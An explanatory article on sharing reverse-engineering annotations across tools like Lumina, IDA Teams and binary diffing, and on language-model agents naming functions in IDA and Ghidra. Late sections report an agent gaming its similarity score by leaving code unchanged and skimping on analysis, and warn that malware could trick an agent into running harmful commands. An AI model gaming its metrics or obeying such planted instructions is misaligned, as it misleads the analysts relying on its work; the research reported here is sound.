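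The server cannot score accuracy directly, whatever the formula is. It holds a hash and some notes, and nobody can recover a function's code from its hash, so the server cannot check whether a function called read_file reads files. It could count how many people agree. Bonvicini noticed that it returns a "popularity" figure with each record, which he guessed was a count of pushes, but there is no evidence that this figure affects the score.

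The server keeps replaced annotations. In another example from the command reference, a user called alice pushes a function as calc_things from one file, then as math_things from another, and the second name becomes the current one. The history lists both names and can show the user, time and source file for each, but like Ghidra's history, it has no field for the reason for a change. Hex-Rays documents this view only for administrators of private Lumina servers, which organisations can buy to keep their annotations in-house. Other users who look up the function would see math_things, with no sign of the earlier name.

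According to Hex-Rays, IDA can list the matching annotations from Lumina and let analysts choose which to apply, and analysts can undo them until the window closes. A separate command applies everything at once, which is faster. But a wrong name can then enter many unrelated projects, whereas in a single project database it misleads only the people working on one program.

Pushing annotations can also reveal what an analyst is working on. In 2020 Bonvicini found that each push included the computer's name, the hash of the analysed file, and the full paths of the file and the database, so a folder named after a client would have disclosed the client. He wrote a small private server as an alternative, with a simpler conflict rule that keeps the most recent push. Hex-Rays' own private server lets administrators list the functions that users looked up without success, according to *Lumina Server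 Administration*. A function that appears there repeatedly would be a good one to name next.

Outside developers have tried to extend Lumina to Binary Ninja. *IDA's Lumina feature, reimplemented for Binary Ninja* reports that its hashes match IDA's about 85 per cent of the time. Some mismatches arise because the two suites analyse the same code differently, for example by ending a function at different points. Since IDA 9.5, Hex-Rays has also supplied the public server with 50 million curated function signatures, so users no longer depend only on what others push.

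### One function with two names

Suppose Ana and Ben are working on the invented program from the first section, and both reach the unnamed function at 40F880. Ana sees it open a file, so she names it read_file, fills in the prototype and writes two comments. Ben notices that it sometimes reads from a network connection, so he gives it a better name, read_stream, but adds no prototype or comments.

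With CollabREate, the result depends on timing. If Ben renames the function an hour after Ana, the name in her database changes to read_stream, and she may not notice. If they rename it at the same moment, their messages can cross. Ana's database then replaces read_file with read_stream while Ben's does the reverse, and nothing prompts the plug-in to report a problem.

Suppose Ana and Ben use IDA Teams, and Ana pushes her work first. When Ben pulls it, IDA detects that both of them have changed the name at 40F880 since their last common version, and opens the merge view. Ana's comments merge automatically because Ben wrote none. Ben has to choose a name, but can look at the code or ask Ana first. Whoever merges second makes the decision and may know less about the function, but has at least seen both names.

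With Lumina, Ana's push creates the record, and Ben's push can replace it if it scores higher. If the score rewards completeness, as Hex-Rays' wording suggests, Ana's record stays even though her name for the function is less accurate. Ben could probably replace it by writing more comments, even poor ones. Ana's comments would then survive only in the history, unless Ben's database already contained them. An analyst elsewhere who doesn't know Ana or Ben could also pull the name read_file if their program includes the same function.

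| System | What analysts exchange | Smallest unit | What happens to rival names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabREate | Edits, as they happen | One action | The last update to arrive replaces the other |
| CrowdRE | Commits to a central server | One function | Both remain, and each reader chooses |
| Ghidra Server | Checked-in versions of a program file | One file | The conflict alerts the team, which may restore an earlier version |
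| BinSync | Annotations that several suites can represent, through Git | One item, such as a comment or structure | Its readme gives no rule |
| IDA Teams | Versions of a database, through Git or Vault | One file, merged item by item | The person merging chooses |
| Lumina | Annotations filed under a function's hash | One function | The higher score wins, and the server keeps a history |

Ghidra Server and IDA Teams both let analysts attach a message to each version, and Ben could use that message to explain his choice. But the message applies to the whole version, which might include fifty other names.

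### Does sharing save time?

Wong carried out the interviews in November 2021 as a master's student at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The participants came from US Air Force units that reverse engineer software daily, and each had at least five years' experience. In interviews of 50 to 100 minutes, Wong asked each person to recall one past team project, built a timeline of it with them, and went through the important decisions one at a time. This technique, the Critical Decision Method, encourages people to describe particular events rather than give general opinions, but it relies on memory.

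The teams sat close together and often solved problems by looking over each other's shoulders. This was quick but left no record unless somebody wrote one afterwards. Six of the eight people used Jira, which tracks who is doing which task, and five kept findings in Confluence, a shared wiki. The teams therefore kept much of what they knew outside the project database.

Handovers were a particular problem. A project with three to five engineers could last about six months, and people sometimes left before the end. Their replacements could spend more time catching up than making progress, partly because they repeated old analyses to see how a colleague had reached a conclusion. One participant said that some veterans also refused to share what they knew, and Wong suggests that they may have wanted to remain irreplaceable. Software can do little about such refusals, but Wong proposes attaching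 a record of the analyst's actions to each Ghidra check-in, similar to the history SensorRE captures.

Participants believed that sharing saved them time. One said that seeing colleagues' past and planned work kept people from repeating a fruitless search. Another estimated that assigning two people to the same problem was unnecessary nine times out of ten. But Wong did not measure how long any task took with or without a shared database. The sample was small and came entirely from the Department of Defense. Participants also credited the task tracker, the wiki and group chat with many of the same benefits as Ghidra Server. The interviews are decent evidence that experienced teams consider duplicated work a waste of time, but much weaker evidence of how much duplication shared annotations prevent.

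The makers of the tools offer less evidence. Hex-Rays claims that Lumina reduces analysis time, sometimes dramatically, and that Teams prevents duplicated effort, but gives no measurements for either. Eagle and Vidas describe how CollabREate works but don't test it on users. The claim for Lumina is plausible for common library functions, since an analyst doesn't need to read the code of a function that has been correctly matched. Bonvicini agreed that Lumina recognises such functions quickly but thought it poorly suited to collaborative work.

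A team that uses Git could roughly estimate duplicated work by counting conflicts over names, because each conflict marks a function that two people studied separately. The count would miss cases where both chose the same name. It would also miss the cases where sharing helped most, when an analyst opened a function, found a colleague's name already there and moved on.

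## How are annotations carried to a new version of a program?

The names and comments in an annotation database are attached to addresses, and after a program is updated, those addresses may hold something else. Starting again would repeat most of the work, so reverse engineers use comparison tools to match functions in the old version with their counterparts in the new one, then copy the annotations across. *Plugin focus*, by Koret, the developer of the comparison tool Diaphora, lists this as one of three common reasons for comparing binaries, along with studying security patches and importing names from open-source libraries.

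### Why old notes stop lining up

A compiler usually places functions one after another, so adding 64 bytes to one function can shift all the later ones by 64 bytes. Unedited functions can also change, because the distance stored in a call instruction changes if the new code lies between the call and its target.

A different compiler or different settings can change the functions themselves. Compilers offer optimisation levels, commonly from O0 (almost none) to O3 (aggressive). At higher levels they do more inlining, which copies a function into the places that call it, and the original may then disappear. *N2NMatcher* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Zlib, a compression library that has separate functions called inflate, inflateStateCheck and updatewindow when compiled at O1. The download tool Curl includes the same source code, but when the researchers compiled it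 at O3, all three became a single function. An analyst's notes on updatewindow would then have no separate function to be attached to.

Jia and colleagues compiled 84 programs with nine compiler versions at four optimisation levels, then used debugging information to trace each compiled function back to its source. When two binaries came from different compilers at the same optimisation level, 56.8 per cent of functions had an exact counterpart, meaning one built from the same source functions. The figure was 39.9 per cent when only the optimisation level changed and 30.2 per cent when both did. Most of the remaining functions partly overlapped with one or more functions in the other binary.

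These figures describe the binaries themselves, so even a perfect matcher could not have found more exact pairs. However, the researchers chose programs compiled with link-time optimisation, which allows inlining across source files and makes matching harder. Matching is probably easier for an ordinary update, because software makers tend to keep the same compiler and settings between releases.

### Matching methods, from strict to loose

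The strictest methods accept only identical code. *Version Tracking Program Correlators* describes several in Ghidra's Version Tracking tool. One pairs functions with identical bytes. Another ignores operands, the parts of an instruction that specify registers, numbers and addresses, so it still works if a call's target has moved. (Lumina's hashes ignore addresses for the same reason.) Both methods require the code to occur exactly once in each version. If several functions share identical code, a separate method lists every possible pair and gives each lower confidence.

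FLIRT recognises functions from standard libraries, which make up about half of the functions in real programs, according to Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*. Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0* dates FLIRT to 1996. For each library function, FLIRT stores the first 32 bytes, with blanks for any that may vary between programs. If two functions share this pattern, IDA compares a checksum of the bytes that follow, up to the next blank.

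Lumina can mismatch functions that differ only in what they call, but FLIRT has an extra step to distinguish them. To tell strupr from strlwr, which convert text to upper and lower case, IDA first identifies whether the function calls toupper or tolower. Other functions, such as remove and unlink, can be identical, so the person who builds the signature file has to decide which to include.

Analysts can also make FLIRT signatures from their own named functions and apply them to the next version. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* recommends this for long projects with frequent releases, if the compiler settings have not changed too much.

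BinDiff tolerates more change because it compares structure. According to zynamics' *BinDiff Manual*, it treats each function as a flow graph, with basic blocks as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. It first compares properties such as the number of blocks, edges and calls, and pairs two functions if each is the only one in its version with a particular combination of these. It then looks at the functions that call, or are called by, each matched pair. This group is much smaller, so a property shared by many functions in the whole program may be unique within it. Diaphora works in a similar way but can also compare decompiled code. It copies structures and other type definitions as well as names and comments.

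Ghidra's BSim (short for "behavioural similarity") searches for functions that do similar things even if their instructions differ. The decompiler breaks each function into small pieces of data flow and control flow, called features (unrelated to features in a neural network). According to Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim*, by design, these features exclude constants, register names and data types. BSim compares two functions by the cosine similarity of their feature lists, giving rare features more weight than common ones. If each function has ten equally weighted features and they share eight, their similarity is 8 / (√10 × √10), or 0.8.

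Researchers have also trained neural networks to turn each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that compiled copies of the same source function get similar lists. An analyst can use either BSim or embeddings to search a large collection for the functions most similar to a given one, but the most similar function is not always the right match.

### A run on four functions

Suppose the invented program from the first section receives an update. The old database has names for three functions:

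- decrypt_buffer, which combines each byte with a key
- read_file, at address 40F880
- load_licence, which calls the other two and then checks an expiry date

The developers have not changed decrypt_buffer. They have edited read_file to reject very large files, moved the expiry check out of load_licence into its own function, and added write_file. The new binary is stripped, so all five of its functions have default names.

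The tool begins by finding anchors, which are pairs of functions, one from each version, that it is unlikely to mismatch. decrypt_buffer makes no calls and refers to no fixed addresses, so its bytes are the same in both versions even though it has moved. The operating system's routines for opening, reading and closing files also work as anchors because stripping doesn't remove their names. Quarkslab's *Binary diffing*, the documentation for the tool QBinDiff, notes that imported functions like these greatly improve the tool's matches.

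The tool then follows the call graph to match more functions. Only one function in each version calls decrypt_buffer, so the tool pairs load_licence in the old version with sub_411300 in the new one. sub_411300 also calls sub_40F8C0 and sub_4113A0. Only sub_40F8C0 opens, reads and closes a file, so the tool pairs it with read_file.

Next, the tool scores each pair. BinDiff's formula for two functions, with approximate weights, is:

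similarity = confidence × (0.25 × edges + 0.15 × blocks + 0.10 × instructions + 0.50 × shape)

The first three terms in the brackets are the fractions of edges, blocks and instructions that match. The last, the shape term, compares a number calculated from the structure of each flow graph. If 12 of 15 edges, 10 of 12 blocks and 54 of 60 instructions match in read_file, and the shape term is 0.8, the sum in the brackets is about 0.82. Confidence depends on how reliable the matching methods were. If confidence is 0.9, the final score is 0.73.

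The analyst then reviews the proposed pairs, perhaps by comparing the two versions of read_file side by side. Ghidra's *Version Tracking Matches Table* describes a match as an "opinion" that two items are equivalent, which the analyst can accept or reject. Once the analyst accepts a match, Ghidra can copy the names, comments and types.

| Old function | What changed | Match in the new version | What happens to the notes |
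|---|---|---|---|
| decrypt_buffer | Nothing | Exact | They all carry over |
| read_file | Edited | Partial, with a score of 0.73 | They carry over, but do not mention the new size limit |
| load_licence | Split in two | The part that reads and decrypts | Notes on the expiry check lose their place |
| None | write_file added | None | There are no notes to copy |

The split function is the hardest to handle. Ghidra allows each old function only one accepted counterpart, so an analyst who matches load_licence to sub_411300 cannot also match it to sub_4113A0. The notes on the expiry check belong in sub_4113A0, and the analyst may have to move them there by hand. Jia and colleagues propose matching groups of functions instead, which would keep both halves of load_licence together. Matching features between dictionaries raises the same problem, because one feature can split into several.

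### How often is the top match right?

Shi, Chen and colleagues tested nine tools for *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025). For each of 1,000 functions, a tool had to find another compiled copy of it in a pool of 10,000. The table shows how often four of the tools ranked the correct copy first when the compiler was allowed to inline. HermesSim and GMN use graphs of the code, SAFE uses assembly language, and DeJina is a text-embedding model that the researchers adapted to read decompiled code.

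| Tool | Different optimisation levels | Different compilers or versions | Any mix of settings and processor types | The same mix, with a pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeJina | 89.1% | 93.6% | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| HermesSim | 88.3% | 94.6% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| GMN | 58.2% | 65.7% | 42.2% | 28.6% |
| SAFE | 16.2% | 13.3% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Inlining explains much of the difficulty. Without it, DeJina's accuracy across optimisation levels rose to 95.8 per cent. When DeJina or HermesSim failed to rank the correct copy in the top ten, the two copies had different functions inlined into them in more than 80 per cent of cases, compared with about a third of all test cases.

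The results also depend on the benchmark. In *EXHIB* (2026), Fan, Won and colleagues changed the compiler, its version and the optimisation level together. HermesSim ranked the right function first 72 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the next-best tool. On programs that different people had written to solve the same contest problem, HermesSim's accuracy fell to 21 per cent, and the best tool reached 34 per cent. Matching is therefore likely to work poorly if the developers have rewritten a function from scratch, even if it still does the same job.

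*Assessing the Effects of Source Language on Binary Similarity Tools* (Doty and Kulkarni, 2025) tested BSim on copies of standard command-line programs compiled at different optimisation levels. It counted a success if the correct function was anywhere among the 1,000 nearest results. With C programs, BSim succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time between O2 and O3, but only 66.6 per cent between O0 and O3. With Rust programs, the figures were 97.9 and 32.4 per cent. The test was lenient, because the C databases held only about 12,000 to 17,000 functions each and few analysts would read through 1,000 candidates.

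None of these tests closely resembles a software update. Most recompile the same source code, whereas developers also edit it. Shi and colleagues always included a correct answer in the pool, so their test did not measure how often a tool finds a false match for a new function such as write_file. They also excluded functions with fewer than five basic blocks, which removed about three-quarters of their collection. Fan and colleagues used the same cut-off. Hex-Rays considers short functions the most prone to wrong recognition, so accuracy across a whole program could be lower.

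Both benchmarks use function names to decide which matches are correct, but a compiler may merge code from other functions into one copy and not the other. *Towards an Oracle for Binary Decomposition Under Compilation Variance* (2025) found that in the hardest comparisons between compilers, about one in three pairs of functions with the same name did different things. The name might still be useful, but comments copied with it could leave out part of what the new function does.

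*Improved Algorithm for the Network Alignment Problem with Application to Binary Diffing* (2021) tests BinDiff and Diaphora on a task closer to the analyst's, matching functions between successive versions of real programs. The researchers worked out the correct matches by hand. Both tools did well on simple cases but poorly on harder ones, which the researchers blamed on "greedy" matching. A greedy tool settles the pairs that look best locally and then builds on them, so an early mistake can affect later matches. QBinDiff instead looks for the pairing that best fits the whole call graph.

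### How a wrong name spreads

In the example, the tool used decrypt_buffer to find the right counterpart for read_file. If decrypt_buffer had changed too, the tool might have relied on structure instead. The new write_file could easily have the same structure as the old read_file, since both open a file, process some bytes and close it. The edited read_file has extra blocks, so write_file might be the only function in the update with the old structure. The tool would then match the old read_file to the new write_file and copy the name read_file to the wrong function.

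Every call to write_file would now appear as a call to read_file. The mistake could also cause more false matches, because the tool uses each matched pair to find others. It might match a function that saves settings with the old load_settings, since both appear to call read_file. The names would then seem to support each other, although they all depended on the same mistake.

Hex-Rays designed FLIRT on the principle that a wrong name is worse than no name, so FLIRT ignores functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name. In Ghidra's automatic mode, the exact-match methods skip functions shorter than ten bytes by default. Ghidra can also infer that two functions match because their callers are an accepted match. According to *VT AutoVT*, Ghidra applies such a match automatically only if at least two references from accepted matches support it and no other match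 conflicts with it. One wrongly matched caller would therefore not be enough to spread a name, but two could be. The page warns that automatic matching may still make mistakes.

Analysts can set a stricter threshold than the tool does. In a comparison of vehicle firmware, *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026) ignored matches with less than 95 per cent confidence when the analysis needed high assurance. Koret used a lower threshold when he compared a program containing the SQLite database engine with a copy of SQLite that still had its names. Diaphora found 237 exact matches and about 1,000 partial ones. He imported the partial matches that scored at least 0.6, after looking briefly at some of them. This saved a lot of work, but he did not report how many of the imported names were wrong. A sensible threshold also depends on the tool. Ghidra warns users not to compare scores from different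 matching methods, even within its own suite.

An annotation copied to a new version can be wrong even when the two functions have a high similarity score. BinDiff ignores operands when it calculates similarity, so a function can score 1.0 even if the developers reduced a limit from 4096 bytes to 512. The old comment "reads at most 4096 bytes" would then be wrong. BSim ignores data types, and Ghidra's *Evaluating Matches and Applying Information* warns that even a match with a similarity of 1.0 can bring in incorrect data types. Ghidra therefore lets analysts copy only the name, or the name and parameters with empty placeholders for any structures.

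Importing can also destroy good notes. BinDiff's manual warns that its import overwrites local names already in the new database. Diaphora has an option to import only into functions whose names still begin with "sub_", which protects names the analyst has already chosen.

If an analyst finds a false match in Ghidra, clearing the match removes the annotations copied through it. Ghidra's documentation recommends keeping accepted matches even after copying the annotations, partly because the matches show where the annotations came from. An analyst who doubts a copied name such as read_file can then check which old function it came from and which method matched the two functions.

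## Do language-model assistants in reverse-engineering suites improve understanding?

Language models can also name functions, and unlike comparison tools, they don't need an annotated earlier version to copy from. A model reads the decompiler's output and writes a name, comment or type within seconds. In the most detailed human trial, model assistance roughly doubled the rate at which novices worked out what a program did but made little difference to experts. Databases also gained many more annotations, but the model-written ones had no measurable link with understanding.

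### From one function to the whole database

The simplest assistants are plug-ins that work on one function at a time. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) built a typical one for IDA Pro as part of their study *Decompiling the Synergy*. The analyst right-clicks a function and chooses a task, such as summarising it or renaming its variables. The plug-in sends the model a description of the task, the output format, a short example and the function's decompiled code. It then adds the reply to the database as a comment or a set of new names.

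The model receives only what the plug-in sends. For the function at 40F880 in the invented program, that would include the code that opens and reads a file, but not the caller that passes "settings.ini".

An agent can look for that context itself. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many agents reach reverse-engineering suites through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *PyGhidra-MCP*, for example, lets agents use Ghidra through MCP.

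An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The agent might request the decompiled text of the function at 40F880, then its cross-references, then the code of one caller. The server carries out each request in the suite and returns the result as text. If the agent calls a tool to rename the function, the server changes the name in the database.

*idamesh*, a server for IDA, has tools for reading, searching and analysing a program, and others for renaming and retyping items, adding comments and patching bytes. It also lets several agents work in parallel. angr's *MCP Server* describes a similar tool for that analysis platform, which shows each edit on the analyst's screen as the agent makes it.

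Volunteers wrote many of the early MCP servers, but the makers of the suites now supply their own. The developer mrexodia recommends in *IDA Pro MCP* that users switch to the official Hex-Rays server. Binary Ninja (2026) included a server in version 6.0 of its suite. Agents can also work without MCP by writing and running their own scripts with idalib, a library for controlling IDA from code. Hex-Rays' *What's new?* points to instructions for agents that do this.

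An agent with these tools can rename hundreds of functions that no analyst has looked at. Unless the server marks the new names as machine-written, a colleague who opens the database later cannot tell them from names a person chose.

### Naming called functions first

The order in which an assistant names functions affects what it can work out. In bottom-up renaming, it starts with functions that call no unnamed functions, names those, and then moves up to their callers. Suppose the assistant starts at the top of the invented program instead and meets this code:

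`sub_40F880(v2, v5, 4096); sub_401C20(v5, v6); if (v5[3] < v9) return -1;`

This could be part of almost any program. If the assistant has already named the two called functions, the same code reads:

`read_file(v2, v5, 4096); decrypt_buffer(v5, v6); if (v5[3] < v9) return -1;`

Without reading the code of either called function, the model can now infer that the program decrypts a file and checks a value inside it. This matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The order is harder to apply when two functions call each other or when the program calculates which function to call as it runs.

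One expert in the trial by Basque and colleagues questioned the model about functions from the bottom up and thought this order improved its answers. Across the trial, participants viewed a function for an average of 26 seconds when they worked this way, compared with 47 seconds when they went through functions in linear order. The effect was small by the study's measure, and a shorter viewing time doesn't show that the names were better.

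Some suggested instructions use a different order. *Binary Ninja*, the page for a community-built server, has the agent start at the program's entry point and follow the calls from there. This may give the agent an early idea of the program's purpose, but the agent can reach a caller before it has named the functions that the caller uses.

Bottom-up renaming also passes mistakes from functions to their callers, and even a reasonable name can mislead. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Windows malware. A renaming step had given the name unhookModuleExports to a function that removes the hooks security software uses to monitor other programs. The researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a caller containing this name and asked which attack techniques the caller used. The model correctly listed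 the disabling of security software, but added four incorrect techniques. One was a way to steal passwords, which the model had guessed from the word "unhook" without seeing the function's code.

Sometimes the missing evidence is in a function's callers. In another example from Xuan and colleagues, a function collects browser cookies and saves them in a file. A model decided that the function was not preparing data for theft, because nothing in it sent the file anywhere. Xuan and colleagues therefore let their agent fetch the code of callers and called functions when needed. An assistant that works from the bottom up could similarly finish by rechecking the names of low-level functions, once it knows what their callers do.

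### A trial with 48 analysts

Basque and colleagues began with an online survey of 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About a third used them often or always. Two-thirds found them occasionally helpful, a quarter found them highly helpful, and 7 per cent found them unhelpful. The most common use was summarising functions (64 per cent), compared with 28 per cent for renaming variables and 23 per cent for renaming functions. Respondents complained about misleading answers and said that the models did worse on large or deliberately obscured code.

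Forty-eight of these people then took part in an experiment. Half were self-described experts with six years' experience on average, and half were novices with two. Each person studied two stripped programs in IDA Pro and could not run them. One program was a server that carried out commands from a client, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code.

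The researchers turned the assistant on for only one of the two programs, chosen at random for each participant. GPT-4o was the default model, but participants could switch to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro. In total, the 48 participants worked for 109 hours and sent the models 1,517 requests.

Participants had to explain in writing how someone could get the program to reveal a secret. Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8, and the study divided the score by the time taken:

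understanding rate = score ÷ minutes

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the assistant and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98 per cent when calculated from the unrounded rates. Experts' rates barely changed, and the study found no significant difference between novices with the assistant and experts with or without it.

The trial randomly assigned which program each person studied with the assistant's help, so it is fairly good evidence that the assistant caused the novices' gain. It is less clear what they gained, because the rate goes up whether someone writes a better explanation or the same one in less time.

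The scoring may have favoured the assistant too. Participants earned a point for each well-known algorithm they named, and these made up three of the eight points for the server and two of the eight for the file manager. Models are good at naming such algorithms. In the slides for their talk, Basque and colleagues show a decompiled function full of shifts and additions, with a one-line answer saying that it decrypts data with the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA). The code contains the number −1640531527, which is how a decompiler may display TEA's well-known constant, 0x9E3779B9. An expert might recognise the constant or the shape of the loop, but a novice could earn the point by copying the model's answer into the explanation without following the code.

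One expert in the study feared that novices would get through many programs "without actually understanding what's going on". A follow-up test without the assistant, perhaps a week later, would show how much the novices had learned.

Experts worked through four functions that used familiar algorithms, including TEA and a Base64 decoder, about 2.4 times as fast with the assistant. (The study gives this speed-up as "up to" 2.4 times in one place and "at least" 248 per cent in another, so the exact figure is uncertain.) But they spent over three times as long on two functions with custom logic, and returned to one of them, a request handler, far more often. As a result, they were no faster overall.

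Mistakes were equally common with and without the assistant. Of the 96 explanations, ten from each condition contained at least one misunderstanding. But three people who used the assistant reported a memory flaw that didn't exist, because the model had suggested it when they asked for vulnerabilities. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved.

The slides report these as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1 per cent. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the models were wrong, because it includes only hallucinations that reached a participant's final explanation. Many of the names the models wrote were also wrong.

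### More names, but not more understanding

With the assistant, the average number of annotations per program rose from 54 to 84 in experts' databases and from 41 to 67 in novices'. These are increases of 56 and 63 per cent, but the study's abstract reports an increase of at least 66 per cent.

Basque and colleagues checked function names by hand and counted a name as correct if it meant the same as the original. For example, they accepted handle_connection for handle_request. On 13 functions that implemented well-known algorithms, 85 per cent of the models' names were correct, compared with 66 per cent of people's. On the other 37 functions, 57 per cent of the models' names and 65 per cent of people's were correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82).

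The study reports a statistically significant difference on well-known algorithms, but the published PDF gives the p-value as 0.4, far above the study's 0.05 threshold. This may be a misprint for 0.04. If 0.4 is correct, the difference is not significant, and 13 functions are too few to determine whether a real difference exists.

These figures matter for bottom-up renaming because errors compound. If a caller depends on two ordinary functions and each name has a 57 per cent chance of being right, both will be right only about a third of the time (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32), assuming the errors are independent. For two well-known algorithms, the chance that both names are right is about 72 per cent. Names that people write are also unreliable, since about a third of them were wrong.

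Participants who made more annotations by hand tended to score higher for understanding (p = 0.01), but the number of annotations the model wrote had no significant correlation with understanding (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that naming is a way of understanding, because an analyst who types a name has to commit to a view of what the function does, and an automatic name lets the analyst skip that step.

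It is plausible that naming improves understanding, but the correlation cannot establish it. People may write more names because they already understand more of the program. A skilled or persistent analyst would also tend to write more names and get a higher score, even if naming had no effect. The trial assigned the assistant at random but let people annotate as much as they liked, so it cannot separate these explanations.

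The study counted a name as a human annotation even if the participant typed it after reading the model's summary. Participants renamed a function by hand straight after a summary 154 times, and those who did so more often tended to have higher understanding rates. Some of the benefit credited to human names may therefore have come from the model's explanations. In addition, the model could write annotations in only half of the sessions, which would make a weak correlation harder to detect.

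A direct test would randomly assign analysts to choose names themselves, accept the model's names or edit its suggestions, then ask them all the same questions about the program. Neither the trial nor *RE-Mind* settled whether annotations help the next reader. If the benefit comes from writing a name, that reader would miss it even when a human colleague had chosen every name.

The results so far give some support to asking the model for a summary early and then choosing the name oneself. Participants who finished questioning the model on their first visit to a function averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for all participants. The ten best performers made 1.7 requests per function, while the ten worst made 3.4. But people probably ask more questions about functions they find confusing, so the extra requests may result from difficulty rather than cause it.

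All the models in the trial date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are much better at reading code, so the 57 per cent figure probably understates their accuracy on unfamiliar functions. The effect on analysts is harder to predict, because better names would mislead them less often but might also give them less reason to read the code.

### An agent alone with the database

In the trial, a person decided which functions to ask about. Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, left that choice to an agent. They connected it to Ghidra through an existing MCP server, and it could decompile functions, rename symbols and change types as it chose. They aimed to produce a project file that an analyst could use afterwards.

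The agent analysed the first few functions thoroughly, then took shortcuts. In programs with hundreds of functions, it gave only 10 to 15 per cent of them what the researchers considered genuine analysis. It renamed some functions on the strength of a single cross-reference and left others alone when it was unsure. Many of its types were wrong. It also worked out functions' parameters but later got them wrong when analysing a caller, so names and types became inconsistent across the program.

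Archibald and Thijssen's account of how an agent can fail is useful, but it is not a precise measurement. They don't define "genuine" analysis or report results for individual programs, and they name Anthropic's agent software but not the version of the model. They steered the agent towards assembly language to avoid the decompiler's mistakes. Assembly is usually longer than decompiled code, so this may have made it harder for the agent to keep track of the program. Newer agents can work on much longer tasks, and their coverage is probably better.

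The agent could have avoided the inconsistent names by looking up the first function in the database again instead of relying on its memory. Some tools now encourage such lookups. Binary Ninja's *Sidekick 5.0* (2025) describes an assistant that saves its findings in a notebook the analyst can edit. According to Binary Ninja's *MCP Server*, each new chat in the same workspace begins with a summary of recent evidence and open questions.

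Archibald and Thijssen blamed the failures on a lack of feedback, so in a separate experiment outside the Ghidra database, they gave the agent a score to improve. The agent rewrote decompiled code as C, a compiler turned the C back into a program, and a tool scored how similar its structure was to the original's. Within a few rounds, similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read. The safest way to raise the score was to change as little as possible, so the agent kept the decompiler's names, such as local_8, and avoided working out types.

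Their next score also rewarded readability:

score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × idiom)

The gate is 1 if the recompiled program is at least 0.85 similar to the original, and 0.1 otherwise. Familiarity measures how predictable the code is to a small language model. Simplicity falls as functions get longer and have more branches and nesting, and idiom falls with each leftover such as a variable named v1. A function that passes the gate and has values of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.71 for these three measures scores 0.74.

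In a test on 210 simple C programs, 53 failed to reach the target of 0.75. When the agent could also run commands, for example to compile the code and read the errors, 18 missed the targets. Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge that they used the same score to guide the agent and to judge its work, and that they haven't checked whether people find the code easier to read.

As with perfect decompilation, recompiling the code cannot show whether a name is accurate, and the readability terms in the score don't help much. If the agent changed read_file to write_file throughout the code, the new name would look just as familiar, so the score would hardly change. To catch this, a checker would have to compare the name with what the function does.

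### Where agents get stuck

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and recorded how far they got. The puzzles came from capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver has to find a secret text called a flag. Software checked mechanical steps such as opening a decompiler. A language model judged whether the agent had understood the code, but was not told whether the agent had found the flag. In a sample of 15 runs, it agreed with a human expert on 88 per cent of these judgements.

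The table shows how many runs reached each stage on the harder of the two puzzle collections.

| Stage | Runs that found the flag | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disassemble or decompile the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| State what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Build a program or patch to solve the puzzle | 81% | 54% |

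In failed runs, the agent was just as likely to understand the branches as in successful ones, but much less likely to recognise the algorithm or work out the conditions on the input. It also spent more of its time repeating commands and rereading the same code. An agent stuck like this could still give many functions plausible names, so a well-filled database doesn't show that it understood the program.

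Finding the flag doesn't prove understanding either. On the easier collection, the main algorithm was recognised in 77 per cent of successful runs and 95 per cent of failed ones, probably because many of those puzzles have shortcuts. Opus 4.7 also gave the exact flag for 7.4 per cent of the easier puzzles from their descriptions alone, presumably because it had learned the answers from published solutions.

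Benkraouda and colleagues tried giving agents more money, more rounds or instructions not to give up, and each change fixed only 10 to 15 per cent of the failures it targeted. They take this as a sign that the models lacked skill rather than resources. The evidence is modest, because the larger budget was only $5 per puzzle instead of $3. They also ran each setup once per puzzle, so some of these failures might have been fixed by a second try alone.

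Newer models did not always solve more puzzles. Opus 4.7 solved 62 per cent, up from 52 per cent for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 solved 49 per cent, down from 55 per cent for GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably stronger models, so these solve rates are probably out of date. The gap between naming things and understanding them may also have narrowed, but a higher solve rate alone would not show that.

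Real malware is likely to be harder than any of these tests. The programs in the human trial had no obfuscation, which is code deliberately made confusing. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, cite a study in which two common forms of obfuscation cut the success of automatic decompilation by more than 70 per cent. They also warn that someone could write a program to trick an agent into running harmful commands. An agent that studies malware should therefore work on an isolated machine, especially if it can do more than edit the database.

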